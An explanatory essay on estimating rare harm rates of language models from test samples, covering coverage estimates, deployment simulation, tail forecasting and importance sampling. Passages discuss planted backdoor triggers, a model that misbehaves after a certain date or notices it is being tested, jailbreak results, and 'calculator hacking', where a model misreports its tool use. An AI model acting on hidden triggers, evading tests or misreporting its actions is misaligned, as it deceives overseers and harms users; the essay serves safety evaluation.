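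That margin is wide because it has to hold in the worst case. Skorski shows that the typical (root-mean-square) error for a sample of this size is at most about 0.8 points. The error reaches that maximum for a service with some 11,700 equally common kinds, where about 43 percent of the prompts would be singletons. The developer's sample has far fewer singletons. If it has 400 of them and, say, 100 kinds that appear exactly twice, Skorski's formula gives a typical error of about a quarter of a point.

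The estimate is less stable when the sample is small. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) describes a language model that answers the same question 15 times, with answers that fall into six groups, three of them singletons. Three singletons in 15 answers give an estimate of 20 percent, close to the assumed true value of 21 percent, but one more singleton would have raised it by almost seven points. With 10,000 prompts, labeling errors are a bigger concern. If the labeling software wrongly gives one prompt in a hundred a label of its own, it creates 100 false singletons and raises the estimate from 4 to about 5 percent.

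### What counts as a kind

Coverage depends on how the developer sorts prompts into kinds, so the figure of 4 percent means little without the sorting scheme. Biologists disagree about how to define a species, but they share catalogues of named species, and no such catalogue exists for kinds of prompt. If the developer uses twenty broad topics, the sample will include all of them and coverage will be 100 percent. If the developer counts every distinct text as its own kind, nearly every prompt will be a singleton and coverage will be close to zero.

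Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured this effect on data from wearable sensors that detect what a person is doing. Sorted by activity alone, the recordings from two people fell into 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor made 44 kinds, and adding the intensity of movement made 78, with fewer examples of each. Under a still finer scheme, about 95 percent of use fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. The figure was the same for 275 hospital admissions sorted by the first four characters of the diagnosis code. A high figure was to be expected with so few admissions and so many possible codes, and it reflects how fine the sorting was as much as how risky the system is. Still, merging kinds can only raise the apparent coverage, so a coarse scheme gives a lower limit on the untested share.

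Pal and colleagues count a kind of prompt as supported only once it has enough examples, whereas ordinary coverage requires only one. That is a lenient standard, because a single harmless answer can't rule out, at 95 percent confidence, that prompts of that kind cause harm 95 percent of the time. Many of the kinds the developer counts as covered have therefore had very little testing.

### Testing as the discovery of species

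The idea of applying this estimate to software comes from *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which is about *fuzzers*, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to another program and check for crashes. When a fuzzer runs for a week and finds nothing, its users want to know how much risk remains. Böhme compares them to ecologists who collect insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the program's code can serve as its species.

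One of Böhme's examples is a fuzzer running on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. Yet the fuzzer had found only an estimated 78 percent of the paths it could reach. The other 22 percent were so rare that together they accounted for almost none of the inputs. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimated chance of a new path had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

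Böhme then argues that the chance of meeting a new fault is no greater than the chance of meeting a new species. Böhme first splits every species in two, one for inputs that fail and one for inputs that pass. If no test has failed, all the failing species are undiscovered. The next input can fail only if it belongs to one of them, so the chance of failure cannot exceed the chance of meeting an undiscovered species. Since every sampled input passed, the split does not change the number of singletons, and the Good-Turing estimate stays the same.

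However, the estimate is informative about faults only if inputs of the same kind behave alike, so that one harmless answer is evidence about the rest. Suppose cooking questions are 5 percent of the service's use, and the sample contains about 500 of them, all with harmless answers. The trigger is a cooking question that includes one particular string of characters. A developer who sorts inputs by topic will consider cooking questions one of the best-tested kinds. Böhme's split makes the trigger a separate, undiscovered species, but the developer would still count 400 singletons whether or not the trigger existed.

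In the example, the limit still holds numerically, because 4 percent is far more than the trigger's frequency of one in a billion. But suppose a service's users ask about only fifty things, and each appears many times in the sample. There are no singletons, so the estimated chance of meeting a new species is zero, even though the trigger still exists. This is consistent with the Good-Turing guarantee, because even a typical error of a quarter of a percentage point is more than two million times the trigger's frequency.

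Narrower kinds would make it more plausible that inputs of one kind behave alike, but they would also lower coverage. To be certain of separating the trigger from harmless cooking questions, the developer would need kinds as narrow as single texts, and the sample would then cover almost nothing. A language model can also give different answers to the same text. Böhme's method requires an input always to belong to the same species, so it treats any random choices as part of the input, which makes the kinds narrower still.

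*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018), a shorter paper from the same year, responds to an older objection by the computer scientist John Rushby. An engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them. Software can behave very differently on two almost identical inputs, so Rushby saw little justification for extrapolating from tested cases to untested ones. A simple counterexample to such extrapolation is a program with a branch that it almost never takes. Böhme replies that the statistical methods do not assume smoothness, or anything about how likely a behaviour is, and that typical programs do not resemble the counterexample. The first reply is correct, but the margin of error is wide because the methods make no such assumptions. The second does not help the developer in the example, who knows that this model does resemble the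 counterexample.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, count how many users of a trial version run into each defect, instead of sampling with a fuzzer. How often a fuzzer hits a fault depends on how it generates inputs, and may have little to do with how people use the program. To estimate the chance that the next encounter is with an unknown defect, they divide the number of defects that only one user met by the total number of encounters.

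The estimate is conservative only on average, although they call it a conservative upper bound. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3 percent and the true value averaged 27.7 percent, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53 percent of runs. When a test finds no failures, there are no singletons among the failures, so the estimate is zero however small the sample was. The developer then has to count kinds of prompt instead.

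### Why 4 percent untested does not mean 4 percent harmful

A reader could take the two figures for this sample to be in conflict. About 4 percent of use is of kinds that nobody tested, yet the harm rate is, at 95 percent confidence, below 3 in 10,000. The figures are compatible because the harm rate is an average over tested and untested kinds. Pal and colleagues split a system's accuracy in this way, and the same split works for harm:

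harm rate = 0.96 × (rate in covered kinds) + 0.04 × (rate in missing kinds)

If at most 0.03 percent of all queries get harmful answers, and 4 percent of queries are of kinds missing from the sample, then the harmful rate among those kinds is at most 0.0003 ÷ 0.04, or 0.75 percent. So at least 99 percent of those queries get harmless answers, even though the developer has never seen any of their kinds.

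The evidence for this is the 400 singletons, prompts that were the only ones of their kind. They were a sample of the service's rare uses, and none got a harmful answer. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers among rare uses is also 0.75 percent (3/400), at about 95 percent confidence. If rare uses were often dangerous, some of these prompts would probably have gotten a harmful answer.

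Coverage is therefore a poor way to limit the harm rate when the developer already has a clean result on random prompts. Under Böhme's argument, the chance of a harmful answer would be at most about 4 percent, which is more than a hundred times weaker than the zero-failure limit, which uses the sample size alone. The zero-failure limit is lower whenever a sample has more than three singletons. It would be lower even for Böhme's 24-hour run, which had 95 singletons, if the fuzzer's inputs were independent draws.

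Coverage matters when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the kinds of input missing from the sample grow from 4 to 40 percent of use, while keeping the same proportions to one another. The harm rate could then reach 0.4 × 0.75 percent, or 3 in 1,000, which is ten times the old limit and would mean 300,000 harmful answers a day. The model has not changed, and the original calculation was correct for the earlier mix.

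A change in use that makes one kind of query more common can do more damage. Suppose questions about veterinary doses in a rare dialect make up one query in 10,000 and always get a harmful answer. The sample had a 37 percent chance of missing them, and the true harm rate of one in 10,000 was within the limit. If a chain of animal clinics then builds the model into its software and these questions grow to 1 percent of all queries, the service will give a million harmful answers a day. Similarly, if a news story leads people to try the trigger string in the example, and its frequency rises from one in a billion queries to one in a million, the harm will occur 100 times a day instead of once every ten days.

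### How far public benchmarks are from real use

Testing on a public benchmark starts with a different mix of prompts from the one users send. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Kaur measured similarity by the words in each prompt and by meaning, as represented by a neural network. The average similarity among the benchmark prompts was 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning. The average similarity between benchmark prompts and real queries was about a third as high, at 0.057 by words and 0.055 by meaning.

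Part of that gap would appear with any narrow test set, because prompts on a few subjects resemble each other more than they resemble a varied collection. But Kaur also measured the distance between whole distributions and found that the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from real use. Combining them would therefore not closely approximate what users send.

A clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts limits the harm rate to about one in 174, but only for prompts drawn the way AdvBench's were. If a certain kind of request made up one in 10,000 of that distribution and half of real use, a benchmark of 520 prompts would have a 95 percent chance of containing none. If the model always answered such requests harmfully, the limit would still hold for the benchmark's distribution, but half of the answers in real use would be harmful. Good-Turing would not reveal the problem, because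 it estimates how well a sample covers the distribution it came from. Its coverage estimate could be 100 percent for a benchmark with many examples of every kind of request it contains, even if a kind common in real use were missing.

Kaur measured only ordinary use. Real traffic also includes deliberate attacks, and a set of hostile prompts could closely resemble those attacks, as its designers intend, even if it is far from ordinary questions. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

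### Replaying past conversations

A company that already has a model in service can avoid most of this gap by testing the next model on what users sent to the last one. OpenAI published such a method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes it. The team takes a random sample of de-identified past conversations and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next answer. Other models grade the answers for 20 known types of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about tool use, and an automated audit looks for new types. After release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results with the forecast from the simulation.

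OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages would typically be forecast at about 7 or 15. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13.

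Across all the forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some misbehaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so anyone who knew which ones were common would also get a high correlation. A harder test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that each rate will stay where it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories but no more accurate overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about.

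The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real computing environments. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

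Calculator hacking is also the method's main success at finding something new. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit detected it in a simulation of that model's release. But the team ran this simulation after the behaviour was known, so the result shows only that the audit would have found it in time. The behaviour was also fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the team assumed that the audit would detect any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, it could reliably detect only behaviours more common than about one in 35,000 conversations.

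A changing mix of uses is still a problem when tests replay past conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were still useful for ordinary chat. But people rarely asked chatbots to use tools or carry out longer tasks in those years, and the errors for six types of misbehaviour connected with such work were about 37 times larger than for the other types.

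Even OpenAI's recent data left out some uses. The main study excluded business customers, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Sampling more of the remaining traffic would not cover any of these. Böhme mentions the same problem in ecology, where a net cannot catch species smaller than its mesh, and the Good-Turing estimate does not account for them.

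For uses that the data include, the sample size limits how rare a behaviour can be and still be measured. OpenAI states that its approach cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The samples from the three earlier models had about 200,000 conversations each, so a behaviour at exactly that rate would appear once on average, and not at all in 37 percent of such samples. OpenAI gives the example that a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

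The trigger in the example is 100 times rarer than that, and 5,000 times rarer than the floor of one in 200,000. Replaying 1.3 million conversations instead of testing 10,000 prompts would raise the developer's chance of including the trigger from one in 100,000 to about one in 770.

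## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

Several research groups have tried to use small samples to estimate failure rates that are too low to measure with larger samples or replayed conversations. They measure how likely the model was to fail on prompts that it in fact answered harmlessly.

### Each prompt has its own failure probability

Because a model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, a prompt that passed once may fail on a later try. A prompt's *failure probability* is the share of answers that would be harmful if someone sent it many times. The harm rate is the average of these probabilities over the operating distribution. The trigger in the example has a failure probability of 1, but a prompt with a failure probability of one in 1,000 would almost certainly have passed the developer's test.

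In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how much a test can miss by checking only one answer per request. They gave five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. Each model first gave one answer to each request, choosing the most likely token at every step. The team then sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

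| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and with this many answers even rare mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag 63 percent of the requests even if the tested model never gave a harmful answer. This judge was probably more accurate, since it flagged only 18 percent of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. Even if all of those were false alarms, the same error rate would not explain the 74 percent flagged for Llama-3.1-8B.

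### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest failure probabilities in a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest among many more prompts. A sample of 10,000 shows roughly how risky the riskiest one in 1,000 prompts is, and the riskiest one in 10,000. If the risk rises in a regular way as the fraction shrinks, the developer can extrapolate to the riskiest one in a million.

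The regularity comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. They convert each failure probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

On their assumption, the scores of the riskiest prompts then lie close to a straight line:

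log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. The team fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extends the line to larger n.

If p is written as 10^(−k), each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks k by the same proportion. Suppose that in the developer's sample the tenth-riskiest prompt has a failure probability of one in a million (k = 6) and the riskiest has one in 10,000 (k = 4). These two points, without the other eight, imply that k shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 would then have a k of 2.67, or a failure probability of one in 460. The riskiest in a million would fail one time in 60, and the riskiest in ten million one time in 15.

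Averaging over this whole curve gives a harm rate of about 1.3 in ten million, or 13 harmful answers a day at the service's volume. That is more than 2,000 times lower than the limit of 3 in 10,000 from the clean result. If the curve is right, it supports a claim that the harm rate is this low, which counting harmless answers could not.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000, which were up to 900 times larger. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. The average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86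 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

For a developer, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method relied on typical prompts, which are a poor guide to the riskiest ones.

In most of these tests, the "failure" was one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. The team could calculate that sentence's probability without sampling any answers, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, the team sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecasts for the riskiest prompt were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, though they extended no further than 10,000 prompts.

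Forecasting three orders of magnitude ahead would take the developer from 10,000 prompts to ten million, less than two and a half hours of traffic. The trigger occurs once in a billion prompts, which is another two orders of magnitude away. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work over longer distances, but in one application its overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. They only made forecasts for more prompts from the same source, so their results do not show what happens when the mix of prompts changes.

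### Borrowing failures from a less safe model

The forecast needs a failure probability for each prompt, and measuring a very small one by plain sampling can take millions of answers. Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called *importance sampling*. They take answers from a less safe version of the model, which fails often, and correct for the difference:

estimated failure probability = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

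The sum runs over k answers from the less safe model. For each answer x, h(x) is 1 if x is harmful and 0 if not. P(x) is the probability that the original model would write exactly x, and Q(x) is the probability that the less safe model would.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible harmful answers, A and B:

| Answer | Original model | Less safe model | Weight (P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 in 100,000 | 30% | 0.0003 |
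| B | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 0.00005 |
| Any harmless answer | 99.99% | 50% | counts as 0 |

A tester draws ten answers from the less safe model and gets A three times, B twice and a harmless answer five times. The estimate is (3 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.00005) ÷ 10, or 0.0001, which is the original model's true failure probability. Plain sampling would have taken about 10,000 answers to produce one failure. Ten draws will not usually match the less safe model's probabilities this closely, but the estimate is correct on average. Real answers are much longer, and the probability of any exact text is tiny, but a tester with access to both models can still calculate the ratio from the probabilities they assign to each token.

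The method assumes that the less safe model fails in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original model also gives a third harmful answer, C, one time in 10,000, which doubles its failure probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002. If the less safe model never gives C, the estimate stays at 0.0001 however many answers the tester draws. If it gives C one time in a million, the estimate is still correct on average, but only because each C gets a weight of 100. Nearly every tester would miss C and report half the true figure.

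Angell and colleagues make the second model by *activation steering*, which means changing the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it writes. For harmful requests, they weaken a pattern in these numbers associated with refusing. They then blend in some of the original model's token probabilities, so the second model can still give any answer the original can, including C. However, C could still be too rare to appear in a few hundred answers.

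The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to measure a probability near one in 10,000. The team also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. Phi-4's failure probability was about one in a million on a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19 percent on the most harmful rewording. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about other prompts with the same meaning, even when nobody has designed them as attacks.

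Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested what happens when the second model is suited to the wrong failures. They used a small model that writes children's stories and counted stories above a certain toxicity score as failures. Angell and colleagues' method estimated the failure rate to within 3 percent. Liu and colleagues then lowered the score that counted as a failure and reused the same stories, and the estimate was 58 percent too low. Building a new second model for the wider definition might have fixed this, but a developer looking for unknown failures does not know which definition to use.

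Their own method samples only from the original model. It starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals to copy some of the unfinished ones that look likely to turn harmful and drop some of the others. It then adjusts the weights to keep the total probability the same. With a suitable measure of which answers look likely to turn harmful, its errors after the same change of definition were mostly below 3 percent. However, the reduction in sampling was small, as the best version still needed about half as many samples as plain sampling on another story prompt.

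### Mixing the two models

In 2026, Pernice and Aranguri proposed a method called *logit path extrapolation*, which uses a whole series of models between the safe one and the unsafe one. A model's *logits* are the raw scores that it turns into token probabilities. At each token, the method blends the logits of the two models:

blended logits = α × (original model) + (1 − α) × (less safe variant)

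The blend is the less safe variant at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. The tester starts near the original and moves toward the variant in steps of 0.05, sampling 10 answers at each step, until at least half are harmful. The tester then moves back toward the original, sampling up to 100 answers at each step, and stops when none are harmful. Pernice and Aranguri found that when the harmful share is below 50 percent, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. If 10 percent of answers are harmful at α = 0.6 and 1 percent at α = 0.7, extending the line to α = 1 gives an estimated failure probability of one in 100,000 for the original.

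The researchers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B and a variant with its tendency to refuse removed. As a reference, they sampled 100,000 answers from the original model to each of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. Considering only requests for which a first 100 answers would show no failure, they tested whether the method could distinguish those that produced at least one failure in 100,000 answers from those that produced none. It did so as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times as many answers.

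This 30-fold reduction in answers applies to sorting prompts into riskier and safer ones. It doesn't show that the estimated probabilities were as accurate as those from 30 times as many answers, and that accuracy matters more to a developer who wants to state a harm rate. Pernice and Aranguri also acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold in other settings.

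### From rare answers to rare prompts

Importance sampling and logit path extrapolation, as these teams tested them, start from a prompt the tester already has, but in the example nobody at the company has thought of the trigger prompt.

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways to estimate how often a random prompt would make a language model produce one particular token. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, summarizes their experiments in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. The models always chose the most likely next token, so only the choice of prompt was random. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion, which is how often the trigger occurs, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. The best methods searched for prompts that produced the token and then reweighted them.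 These methods did better than plain sampling, but the models had at most four layers, and the prompts were artificial strings of independently chosen tokens.

The methods of 2025 and 2026 work on full-length answers from models that people use, and they can count as harm anything a judge can recognise. Progress on rare prompts has been slower. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to Wu and Hilton's test and found that the search methods often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because they had found no prompt that produced those tokens. A developer could easily mistake an estimate of zero for evidence of safety.

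Parulekar and Liu's own method avoids this by searching among the model's internal activations instead of among texts. It also breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, if each of nine steps succeeds one time in ten, all nine succeed one time in a billion. The method relies on an assumption about how activations are distributed far from the typical case, and some of its worst underestimates came from errors in that assumption. These experiments, too, used models with one to four layers.

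### Triggers that ordinary prompts do not foreshadow

Suppose someone plants texts in a model's training data that teach it to cause harm whenever a prompt contains a certain random string, and a second model has no such string but the same failure probability on every other prompt. A sample of 10,000 ordinary prompts will almost certainly not contain the string, so the ten highest scores will be the same for both models, and Jones and colleagues' method will give the same forecast. Judged by its likelihood ratio, the forecast is therefore no evidence about whether the string exists.

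The true curve for the planted model follows the fitted line until about one prompt in a billion, then jumps to a failure probability of 1. Extreme value theory does not rule out such a jump, because it describes what happens in large enough samples, which here means billions of prompts. A forecast could be accurate across all three orders of magnitude that Jones and colleagues tested and still fail to predict the jump.

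Logit path extrapolation fails differently. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to a whole testing process instead of a single prompt, so that the prompts could vary. But a variant of the model made by removing refusals would probably keep the planted behaviour. The string would then contribute one failure in a billion at every value of α, while the line fitted to more common failures kept falling. That line could give an estimate of one in a trillion, a thousand times below the true rate.

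*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives an example with no saboteur, in which a model checks whether the year is 2032 yet, behaves well until it is, and then does something completely different. Testers could give the model fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and conclude it was being tested. Hilton hopes that testers could instead specify a very broad range of articles, for instance with the president's name chosen at random, so that a tiny share would convince the model that it was 2032. A method that examined the model's internal structure might then detect the danger without anyone finding a convincing article. But as of October 2025, methods that search for inputs were still more accurate than those that examine internal structure, and Hilton's team had turned to theory about simpler networks.

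There may be no general way to estimate such rare failures. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes picking a program at random from a collection. Half the programs never output 1, and the other half output 1 on exactly one of N possible inputs. For some such collections, it is computationally hard to tell which half the program came from. If outputting 1 counts as failure, a reasonable estimate of the program's failure rate is then 1/(2N), but this estimate comes from knowing how the program was picked rather than from examining it. For the planted string, the comparable knowledge would be who could have altered the training data.

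Perhaps few triggers are perfectly isolated. ARC argues that a model hiding harmful aims would probably mistake a test for real use now and then, and so fail more often in testing than a harmless model. A planted behaviour could also appear on prompts that contain only part of its trigger string. But prompts with half of a random string are nearly as rare in ordinary use as prompts with all of it, so a sample could detect the behaviour only if it also appeared on everyday prompts.

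The estimates can therefore justify beliefs about failures whose probability rises gradually across prompts. The case is strongest for harmful requests that a model usually refuses, because the experiments mainly tested these and found many small failure probabilities leading up to the large ones. The mistakes about veterinary doses in a rare dialect might also qualify, if the model's answers get gradually worse as the language becomes less familiar. A developer who has checked the forecasts against larger samples could reasonably believe that failures of this type occur less than once in a million queries, allowing for an error of a factor of ten or more and assuming that the mix of prompts stays the same.

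If the trigger is a secret string or a particular date, a low forecast doesn't give the developer this justification. A high forecast is still informative, whatever other triggers exist. In the worked example, extending the line to the trigger's frequency gives a forecast that the riskiest prompt in a billion would fail about 30 percent of the time. A developer with that forecast would have had good reason to reject the no-harm claim before anyone found a trigger.

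## What finding one trigger says about others

People who learn of one trigger tend to suspect there are more, but how strongly they should suspect it depends on how the trigger was found. If it turned up among a few thousand randomly drawn prompts, there are probably many like it, because such a small sample would almost never include a trigger if only one existed. If an expert found it after months of trying, there may be few others, and the expert might have found something similar in any model.

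Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues note in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (1998) that methods for finding software defects tend not to select inputs at random from real use, which any measurement of reliability requires. So if someone hunting for defects finds one on the 500th attempt, that doesn't mean the program fails one time in 500 in real use.

### A calculation with three harm rates

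Suppose that before testing, the developer gives a probability of 0.5 to a harm rate of zero, 0.25 to a rate of one in a billion and 0.25 to a rate of one in 10,000. A model with the highest rate gets through 10,000 random prompts without harm 37 percent of the time, and a model with either lower rate almost always does. The third column below shows the probabilities after a clean result, calculated by multiplying each starting probability by the chance of that result and rescaling the products to add up to one.

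| Harm rate | Before testing | After 10,000 harmless answers | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0 |
| One in a billion | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Expected harmful answers a day | 2,500 | 1,100 | 2,700 |

Finding the trigger rules out a harm rate of zero. The last column assumes that someone was equally likely to find it under either of the other two rates, so their relative probabilities stay the same. The expected harm rate rises by a factor of about 2.5, to slightly more than it was before the developer did any testing.

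That rise occurs only because the developer initially thought the model might be perfect. A developer who had ruled out a rate of zero from the start, and split the probability evenly between the other two rates, would have reached 0.73 and 0.27 from the clean result alone, and the discovery would not have changed these probabilities.

The 10,000 harmless answers still count as evidence after the trigger is found. Without them, the discovery would have left the two rates equally likely and the expected number of harmful answers at 5,000 a day instead of 2,700. If the highest rate under consideration had been one in 1,000, the harmless answers would have nearly ruled it out, and finding the trigger would not have made it likely again. The expected number after the discovery would then be about five a day.

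The assumption that the discovery was equally likely under both rates matters much more. The next table replaces it with others.

| Chance of the discovery at a harm rate of one in 10,000, compared with one in a billion | Probability of one in a billion | Probability of one in 10,000 | Expected harmful answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as high | 0.96 | 0.04 | 350 |
| A third as high | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1,100 |
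| Equal | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2,700 |
| Twice as high | 0.58 | 0.42 | 4,200 |
| 10 times as high | 0.21 | 0.79 | 7,900 |
| 100,000 times as high | Under 0.0001 | Over 0.9999 | 10,000 |

The bottom row shows discovery by random sampling. Suppose a harm rate of one in 10,000 would come from 100,000 separate triggers, each as rare as the one in the example. If the developer draws one more random prompt and gets a harmful answer, that result was 100,000 times more likely at this rate than if the model had only one trigger. The developer should then be almost certain that the model has many other triggers.

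The case in the top row can also occur. Suppose the higher rate would come from one fairly common kind of request. A tester who tries common requests first, and moves on to obscure ones only if those produce nothing harmful, is more likely to find a one-in-a-billion trigger if the common requests are safe. Finding the trigger is then weak evidence that the rest of the model is safer. If the discovery was a third as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, it leaves the expected harm unchanged.

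A report from a user is harder to weigh because the absence of other reports is also evidence. Over a year, the service would give 3.65 million harmful answers at the higher rate and about 36 at the lower. Suppose the developer receives exactly one report that year. If users report one harmful answer in 1,000, the higher rate would have produced about 3,650 reports, so receiving only one almost rules out that rate. But users may report only one harmful answer in ten million, perhaps because most do not notice the harm or do not trace it to the service. In that case, the higher rate would usually produce no reports, and receiving exactly one would favor it over the lower rate by a factor of about 70,000.

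A single report can raise the expected harm toward 10,000 cases a day if fewer than about one in 320,000 cases is reported, or lower it toward one case every ten days if more are. Few developers are likely to know the reporting rate to within a factor of ten, so they may learn little from a single report except that the rate of harm is not zero.

### When a successful search is evidence

For a deliberate search, Kaur uses the probability that the search finds harm in a dangerous model, q₁, and the probability that it finds harm in an acceptable one, q₀. If the search finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), and Kaur calls the size of this shift the search's *discrimination*. If the search finds harm, the odds are multiplied by q₁/q₀. The first column of the last table varies this second ratio, with one in 10,000 as the dangerous rate and one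 in a billion as the acceptable rate.

| Success against a dangerous model (q₁) | Success against an acceptable model (q₀) | Shift toward "dangerous" if the search succeeds | Shift toward "acceptable" if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 times | 9 times |
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 times | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 90% | None | None |
| 50% | 1% | 50 times | 2 times |
| 99% | 50% | 2 times | 50 times |

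The first three rows use rates that Kaur made up for illustration. If a search succeeds 90 percent of the time against both acceptable and dangerous models, its success is no evidence about which kind of model was tested. The last two rows show that one outcome of a search can be much more informative than the other. With the rates in the fourth row, a developer should take a success very seriously but be only modestly reassured by a failure.

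In practice, knowing only that a skilled search succeeded has been close to uninformative. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) states that its testers found universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. The effort needed varies much more. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies (2025) reports that the time to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The time a search took therefore helps distinguish between models in a way that its success alone does not.

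In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research organization that tests AI systems, ran identical attacks on four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are good evidence about whether someone with given resources can find a harmful input. They are much weaker evidence about how often a model causes harm in ordinary use, because a model that is easy to attack may still almost never harm a user who isn't attacking it.

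A search can also stop discriminating because of what the testers count as harm. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticizes an earlier study that reported its highest success rate, over 80 percent, for prompts about political activities. Many such prompts ask for nothing that a company would object to, so an acceptable model could answer them. If testers count those answers as successes, q₀ rises along with q₁.

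Kaur considers q₀ harder to estimate than q₁ because it requires trying the search on models already known to be acceptable. A developer who can only put an upper limit on q₀ can still divide q₁ by that limit to find the minimum weight a successful search could have as evidence.

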